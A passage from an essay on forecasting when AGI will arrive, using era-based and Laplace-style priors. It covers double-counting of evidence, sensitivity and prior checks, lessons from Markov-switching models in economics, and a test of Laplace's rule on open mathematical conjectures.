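The more places evidence about recent progress can enter a model, the easier it is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a forecaster notices that AI has boomed since 2012, so they start a fast era in that year, set its rate at 3.3 trials a year, and get a 14% chance of AGI by 2036. Then they look at how quickly benchmark scores have risen, judge this twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not, and double the odds, which raises the forecast to 24%.

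But the benchmark scores rose largely because of the extra researchers and compute that had already raised the forecast to 14%. What matters at the last step is how surprising the scores are once the growth in inputs is known:

P(inputs and scores | AGI by 2036) = P(inputs | AGI by 2036) × P(scores | inputs, AGI by 2036).

Given the inputs, such a rise might have had a 90% chance if AGI is coming by 2036 and a 75% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2 instead of 2, so the forecast rises only to 16%.

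Choosing the boundary date can also exaggerate the speed-up. If the forecaster tries several dates, keeps the one that makes recent years look fastest, and treats the resulting rate as known, random variation will tend to inflate that rate. A change-point model avoids most of this bias by estimating the date and the rate together and averaging over the plausible dates.

Davidson warns of another version, in which the first-trial probability already allows for fast growth. The forecaster may have chosen 1/100 with a booming field in mind, or based it on past projects whose research effort grew unusually fast. If 1/100 was meant as the initial yearly chance for a field with 3.3 trials a year, the chance per trial is about 1/330, and the running example's forecast falls from 14% to 7%. Davidson suggests that anyone who suspects this should give more weight to calendar-year trials.

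Restricting which evidence may enter the prior helps prevent such mistakes. Davidson allows the founding of the field in 1956, the record of other sciences, expert agreement that AGI is possible in principle, and trends in researcher numbers and compute. The prior excludes anything about what AI systems can do or how they work, estimates of how far the field has come, and AI researchers' own forecasts. Even the observation that the best systems are still some way from AGI can be used only after the prior is complete.

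Davidson excludes estimates of the compute that AGI will need, yet two of his compute priors rest on the computation performed by brains and by evolution. He allows these priors on the grounds that they would have been natural guesses in 1956.

Among the progress indicators for era models, researcher numbers and training compute are admitted, while benchmark scores and time horizons are excluded as capability evidence. The earlier forecast of 23% used the 2024 acceleration in benchmark scores to raise the trial rate, so it already includes capability evidence. A forecaster can still make that calculation, but should not raise the result again for the same acceleration.

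Listing each piece of evidence beside the one input it affects would help. Hanson, another of the reviewers, similarly began the *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining that an ideal mathematical paper sets out its assumptions in the abstract and introduction, while others scatter them through the text and make readers search for them. Assumptions are even harder to find in a mixture of several models, each with four or more inputs.

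### Why other forecasts are so much higher

If the fast era continues, the two-rule mixture's median arrival date is in the 2130s. Most forecasters expect AGI far sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, reported in early 2026 that forecasts from prediction markets and compute-based models centred on the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. A 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047, thirteen years earlier than the previous year's survey.

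The table shows how strong the evidence outside the prior must be to raise the mixture's probability of AGI by each date to 50%. It treats the company leaders' outer limit as a 50% chance by the end of 2029. The Metaculus date is from around the start of 2026, as reported by 80,000 Hours.

| Forecast | Even odds by | Mixture's chance by then | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some AI company leaders | end of 2029 | 3.1% | 32 |
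| Metaculus | November 2033 | 6.8% | 14 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 2047 | 18% | 5 |

Different definitions account for some of the gap. The survey's 2047 estimate is for machines that outperform people at every task, and its median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that wording alone can move estimates by ten to fifteen years. They define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work, a lower bar than Davidson's.

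Most of the rest comes from evidence about AI systems, which the prior leaves out. In 2021, Davidson thought this evidence should lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, because AI was far from matching people at jobs such as running a company or doing scientific research. Since then, the time horizons of the best systems have grown exponentially, at least until METR's series ended in May 2026, and forecasts have moved earlier.

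A likelihood ratio of 14 would follow if AI systems as capable as today's would exist by now in 70% of the cases where AGI arrives by late 2033, but in only 5% of the others. The 5% is low because the others include many cases in which AGI takes another century or more, and few of those would already have produced systems that can complete software tasks lasting hours. It could easily be 10%, which would halve the ratio and give a forecast of 34%. The capability evidence would still have raised the forecast fivefold, far more than any choice between the two rules in the mixture could.

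Forecasters' reading of this evidence can change quickly. 80,000 Hours describes how OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, shortened many people's timelines in late 2024 and early 2025. Training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, then helped less than hoped with messier tasks, such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from giving models longer to think, which developers could not keep increasing at the same pace without many more chips. During 2025 the Metaculus date moved from July 2031 to November 2033. In early 2026, many experts shortened their timelines again and began predicting that AI would soon improve itself very rapidly.

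The mixture barely responds to any of this, since one more year without AGI changes its forecast by a fraction of a percentage point. Swings in mood therefore have little effect on the forecast, but it is also slow to change in response to real news. Davidson accepts that such a prior is not worth constructing when the excluded evidence is reliable enough, and gives the example of an iPhone whose release date has already been announced by the company. The evidence on AGI is much less conclusive than an announcement, but much stronger than it was in 2021.

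Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, markets and compute-based models all show it. But these methods are less independent than they look, because researchers and market forecasters read the same benchmark results and react to the same new models, and many of them have read the compute-based forecasts. A forecaster who has already raised the mixture's estimate because of METR's time horizons should therefore treat the Metaculus date mostly as repeating the same evidence, and adjust further only to the extent that Metaculus forecasters know things the first adjustment left out.

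## Testing a regime model before relying on it

In the running example, a forecaster could publish almost any chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 2.6% to nearly 40% without making an arithmetic error. Four checks can show which of these figures deserve any trust. The checks range from simulations that need only the model to tests against actual events.

### Simulating histories from the prior

A prior over hazards and eras implies a prior over whole histories, which the forecaster can check with a prior predictive simulation, without using any data. The forecaster draws every setting at random from its prior, generates an artificial history, and repeats this thousands of times. If most of the histories look absurd, something in the prior is wrong, even if each setting seemed reasonable by itself.

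For simple models, a formula can replace the simulation. There were 24 yearly trials from 1957 to 1980, so Laplace's rule gives AGI a 96% chance of arriving by the end of 1980. With γ = 100 the chance is 20%, and with γ = 300 it is 7%. The forecaster should compare these figures with what an informed person could reasonably have believed in 1956, rather than with what happened next. Rejecting γ = 100 because AGI had not arrived by 1980 would count the 24 failed trials twice. Davidson used a version of this check, moving back and forth between the inputs and the probabilities they implied until both looked reasonable.

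The same check works on the number of eras. Suppose that every era has the same unknown yearly chance of ending and that another era always follows. Over 100 years, the priors used earlier for the exit probability imply:

| Prior on the exit probability | Median number of eras | Chance of ten or more eras |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50 | 91% |
| Beta(2, 18) | 9 | 50% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 8 | 44% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1 to 2 | 0.2% |

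The uniform prior makes every number of eras from 1 to 100 equally likely, which is implausible for a field of research. Even the seemingly cautious Beta(1, 9) prior gives ten or more eras almost half the time. An exit probability of about 3% a year would give four eras a century on average.

A prior can fail this check and still give a usable short-range forecast. Fifteen years without an exit had already corrected most of the error in the uniform prior, so its ten-year forecast was 22%, close to the 25% from Beta(1, 99). The twenty-year forecasts differed more, at 33% for the uniform prior and 43% for Beta(1, 99).

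### Finding the setting that matters most

Next, the forecaster changes one setting at a time and recalculates. This requires a single model that contains all the settings. In the running example, that model sets γ = 100, counts each fast year as 3.3 trials, and gives the slow era's failures their full weight. Each year the fast era has a 6% chance of ending, with at most one new era by 2036. The new era's pace is drawn at random, with a median of 1.8 trials a year (midway between slow and fast on a log scale) and a between-era spread of τ = 1. This model gives a 13% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

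| Setting | Range tried | AGI by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Exit probability | 2% to 20% | 14% to 13% |
| Between-era spread τ | 0.3 to 2 | 13% to 16% |
| Discount weight on the slow era | 1 to 0 | 13% to 17% |
| First-trial probability | 1/300 to 1/50 | 7% to 17% |

The first-trial probability changes the forecast more than twice as much as the discount weight, which has the largest effect of the settings that describe eras. This ranking depends on the range over which each setting is varied, so each range should cover the values the forecaster finds plausible rather than a fixed percentage either side of the central value.

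Changing one setting at a time can also hide how settings interact, so it is worth varying at least the exit probability and τ together. The exit probability hardly matters here because a new era might be faster as well as slower. If a new era always meant one trial a year, raising the exit probability from 2% to 20% would lower the forecast from 13% to 9%. If the fast era could never end, τ would have no effect.

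### Recovering a known break

Before using a model to estimate a break in real data, a forecaster should test it on simulated data. The test is to simulate many series with a known break, fit the model to each, and count how often it detects the break and how often it gets the date right.

Suppose a capability index has 15 yearly gains, which scatter around each era's average with a standard deviation of 0.2 units. After the twelfth year the average rises by 0.34 units, about the size of the jump that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores. The measured difference between the two eras has a standard error of

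0.2 × √(1/12 + 1/3) = 0.13,

so the true shift is 2.6 standard errors. If the forecaster knew the date in advance, the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors would detect the break about three-quarters of the time. But a break could fall at any of 14 dates, and searching all of them produces more false alarms. Keeping the false-alarm rate below 5% takes a threshold of about 2.9, and the method then finds the break only about 40% of the time. Even someone who knew both paces exactly would pick the right year only a little more than half the time.

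If the same break came after the eighth year, the method would find it about 65% of the time. The latest break usually matters most to an arrival forecast, but it has the fewest observations after it.

If a model failed the recovery test, I would stop estimating the break date and average over several plausible dates instead. The failure doesn't mean that no break occurred.

### Scoring forecasts of the past

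The last check is a hindcast with a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If someone believes an event has probability p and reports f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f².

Lower is better, and setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives f = p. The log score, another proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

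Scoring a model on AGI itself is nearly useless. AGI has not arrived in any year so far, so the more pessimistic model always scores better. Laplace's rule gave the 70 years without AGI a probability of 1.4%, the prior with γ = 100 gave them 59%, and someone who thought AGI impossible gave them 100%. That last forecaster's score is perfect now but will become infinitely bad on the log rule in the year AGI arrives. A useful test needs events that sometimes happen. The hindcasts of technology costs described earlier are one source, but they test forecasts of rates of progress, not of arrivals. The longest record of testing models with eras comes from economics.

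### The record in economics

Regime-switching models usually describe the past better than simple models but often forecast worse. In *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models*, Boot and Pick (2014) list studies of exchange rates, US output, unemployment and house prices in which simple benchmarks beat regime-switching models.

Krolzig (2000), in *Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes*, tested Hamilton's two-state model on data that Hamilton had not seen. He fitted it to US output from 1952 to 1984 and forecast each quarter from 1985 to mid-1996, up to eight quarters ahead. A linear autoregression, which predicts growth from its own recent values and has no states, did slightly better overall. Krolzig then simulated data from Hamilton's model, so that the switching model was correct by construction. On these data it forecast better than the linear model, but only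 slightly and only at short horizons. Since the switching model did worse on the real data than in the simulation, he suspected that the economy had changed after 1984 in a way that two states could not represent. A three-state version forecast the recovery from the 1990–91 recession much better than a linear model.

Clements and Krolzig (1998), in *A comparison of the forecast performance of Markov-switching and threshold autoregressive models*, had used the same combination of real and simulated forecasts of US output. Clements, Franses and Swanson (2003), in *Forecasting economic and financial time-series with non-linear models*, explain why the switching model gained so little there. In a simple version, its forecast for h quarters ahead equals the linear forecast plus

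(gap between the states' average growth) × (ρ^h − φ^h) × (probability of the present state minus its long-run share).

ρ measures how persistent the states are, and equals the sum of the two staying probabilities minus 1. φ measures how persistent ordinary fluctuations in growth are. Clements and Krolzig estimated ρ at 0.65 and the equivalent of φ at 0.64, so the middle bracket is almost zero and the switching forecast is almost identical to the linear one. The states did appear in the data, but knowing them added little to a forecast that already used recent growth.

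### Why the true model can forecast badly

Dacco and Satchell (1999), in *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly*, showed that a forecaster who knows the correct switching model can still predict less accurately than a random walk. In a simple model of exchange rates, a small chance of misjudging the next state was enough to cancel the switching model's entire advantage.

A short calculation shows how. Suppose average growth differs by g between two states, and the series spends a share π of its time in the rarer one. A forecaster who ignores the states and always predicts the overall average has an expected squared error of π(1 − π)g², apart from noise. A forecaster who bets on one state has no such error when right and an error of g² when wrong. If the bet is wrong with probability q, the expected cost is qg², so betting is worse than ignoring the states whenever

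q > π(1 − π).

The right-hand side is at most 25%, and it is lower when one state is rare. With Hamilton's estimates, recessions fill 28% of quarters, so the limit is 20%. A forecaster who knows the present state for certain and bets that it will continue is wrong 14% of the time one quarter ahead, but 23% of the time two quarters ahead. That is above the limit, so beyond one quarter it is better to ignore the states.

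Suppose that each year a fast era of AI progress has a 6% chance of ending and a slow era has a 5% chance. By the same arithmetic, a forecaster predicting the pace six or more years ahead does worse by assuming that today's pace will continue than by ignoring eras.

The remedy is to weight the two states by their probabilities instead of assuming one of them. If the probabilities are right, the weighted forecast is never worse on average than one that ignores the states. But its advantage shrinks as the forecast horizon lengthens, and errors in the estimated parameters can eliminate the rest.

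Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005), in *What causes the forecasting failure of Markov-switching models*, measured these effects. They generated 2,000 artificial series of 200 observations from each of several switching models, refitted both a switching and a linear model, and forecast up to eight periods ahead. The switching model was true every time, yet it never reduced the average error by more than 12%, and the gain disappeared at longer horizons. They then split the error into its sources:

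- Unpredictable noise was the largest source one period ahead.
- Wrong predictions of future states were the largest source further ahead, and made up about 60% of the error on average.
- Errors in the estimated parameters made up 10% to 15%.
- Misjudging the present state contributed almost nothing.

The last result probably does not carry over to AI. The simulated states were far apart relative to the noise, so it was easy to tell which one the series was in, whereas a recent change of pace in an AI index is hard to detect. The result about future states should carry over, because no amount of data on the present state shows when it will end.

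Boot and Pick add that the best forecast also uses some data from the other state. With 50 observations, five of them from the present state, weighting all the data optimally cuts the expected squared error by 15% if the two states have the same average, and by about 3% if their averages are one standard deviation apart. This matches the earlier argument for giving old evidence less weight instead of discarding it.

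The choice of test period also affects how well a regime model scores. *Forecasting with Markov switching models* (2015) argues that these models' poor forecasting record comes largely from testing them during the long calm in the US economy after the mid-1980s. If the economy follows a symmetric model with low, middle and high states, a linear model forecasts best while the economy stays in the middle state. O'Toole (2009), in *Exchange Rate Forecasts and Stochastic Trend Breaks*, points out that a period containing breaks is harder to forecast, so a poor score there may not count against a model. He borrows an example from Clements and Hendry in which a scientist rejects Newton's laws because an asteroid knocked a spacecraft off its predicted path.

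Both objections are fair, but they could excuse almost any failure. A forecaster can guard against this by choosing the test periods in advance and reporting separate scores for calm periods and periods with breaks. In *A Monte Carlo study of the forecasting performance of empirical SETAR models*, Clements and Smith (1997) treated each fitted model as true and simulated data from it, to make sure that the forecast period contained the regime changes the model was built to forecast.

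### Sixty series and two scores

Pesaran and colleagues, and Koop and Potter, had each shown that their change-point models forecast well on a single series. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues tested versions of both on 60 US series from 1959 to 2011, alongside other models with and without breaks, in *The contribution of structural break models to forecasting macroeconomic series* (2015). They fitted each model to roughly the first 40% of the data, forecast ahead, then added one observation and repeated this until they reached the end of the data.

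About three-quarters of the series had at least one break. Whether modelling the breaks improved the forecasts depended on the score. One score measured the error of the central forecast, and the other, a log score, measured the probability density the model gave to the actual outcome.

| Series | Horizon | Break model had the smallest central error | No-break model had the best density score |
|---|---|---|---|
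| 39 quarterly | 1 quarter | 85% | about 80% |
| 39 quarterly | 4 quarters | 80% | about 80% |
| 21 monthly | 1 month | 67% | 95% |
| 21 monthly | 12 months | 67% | 100% |

The advantage in central error was usually below 5%, and neither advantage was statistically significant on average. Many of the winners on the density score were rolling-window models, which refit a trend to the latest few years. In an earlier draft, Bauwens and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of model made similar central forecasts but differed in how widely they spread the probability around them.

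The density score is more relevant to an arrival forecast because the forecast is itself a probability. These results therefore give reason to doubt that a formal model of breaks will produce better probabilities than a simple recent trend. They also suggest testing any regime model for an AI index against a trend fitted to the last five years, and using the trend if the model cannot beat it.

### Laplace's rule and open conjectures

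Arrival rules need to be tested on many projects, including some that succeeded. Davidson proposed a backtest on technologies that people foresaw in 1920, but did not run it. A list from that time would include the failures that histories of invention leave out.

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, since a conjecture has a known starting date and a clear finish. Nuño Sempere's *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs in practice* began with 206 conjectures that were open in November 2022, taken from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems. With each year that a conjecture has stayed open counted as one failure, simulated outcomes for the whole list give these predictions:

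| Period from late 2022 | Solved, 90% interval | Solved, 98% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 |
| 10 years | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 |

Sempere planned to count the solutions after three, five and ten years, and to become more sceptical of the rule if a count fell outside the 99% interval. The three-year date passed in late 2025, but no count appears to have been published.

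In 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, with a version for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. Laplace's rule would have given the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, a 2.4% chance of being proved between 2023 and 2026, and the Unique Games Conjecture, which dates from 2002, a 16% chance. Neither proof alone refutes the rule, because a few events on a long list of unlikely ones should happen.

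The timing is much harder to explain. If each conjecture has its own constant chance of being solved, the number solved each year should stay roughly level, falling slowly as the easier ones leave the list. Sempere's intervals imply three or four solutions a year. If the conjectures were independent, the chance of ten or more in the fourth year would be about 0.3%. Ten or more solutions in that year would be strong evidence that something had raised the chances for many conjectures at once.

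A commenter on the experiment noticed this weakness before the burst. The solution rates of different conjectures probably rise and fall together, so the 206 conjectures behave more like one draw from a distribution of yearly rates than like 206 separate tests. This makes the published intervals too narrow. A model with eras would widen them by multiplying every conjecture's chance of being solved by one shared factor.

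Famous proofs attract attention, so a proper test should count every solved problem on the list, scoring 2023 to 2025 separately from 2026. If the count for 2023 to 2025 fell between 6 and 16 and the count for 2026 was far above four, Laplace's rule would have worked until the era changed. Sempere also suggested applying the rule to the 2015 version of Wikipedia's list and checking which problems had been solved by 2022. That would show how well the rule worked before AI could do much mathematics.

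The burst is better evidence against constant hazards than for any particular regime model. A Markov-switching model fitted to the list in 2022 would have had no earlier burst from which to estimate the timing or size of the next one. Counting mathematicians would not have helped either, because the new effort came from machines. An AGI forecast that defines trials by the number of human researchers also leaves out effort from machines.

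### What a published forecast should disclose

Readers can judge a forecast from a regime model only if they can see which parts came from data. A forecaster should publish:

- the definition of AGI, the date when the data end, and whether the forecast is conditional on AGI not having arrived by then;
- every setting, including the first-trial probability, era boundaries, exit probability, discount weight and between-era spread, with the evidence behind each and a note of which ones are guesses;
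- what the model would have predicted in 1956, including the chance of AGI by 1980 and the number of eras in a century;
- the forecast at the low and high end of each setting, and for any pair of settings that strongly affect each other;
- how often the method finds a known break in simulated data of the same length, and how often it reports one that is not there;
- hindcast scores against a constant hazard or a recent trend, for test periods chosen in advance;
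- the assumption about what follows the present era, with the forecast under at least one alternative.
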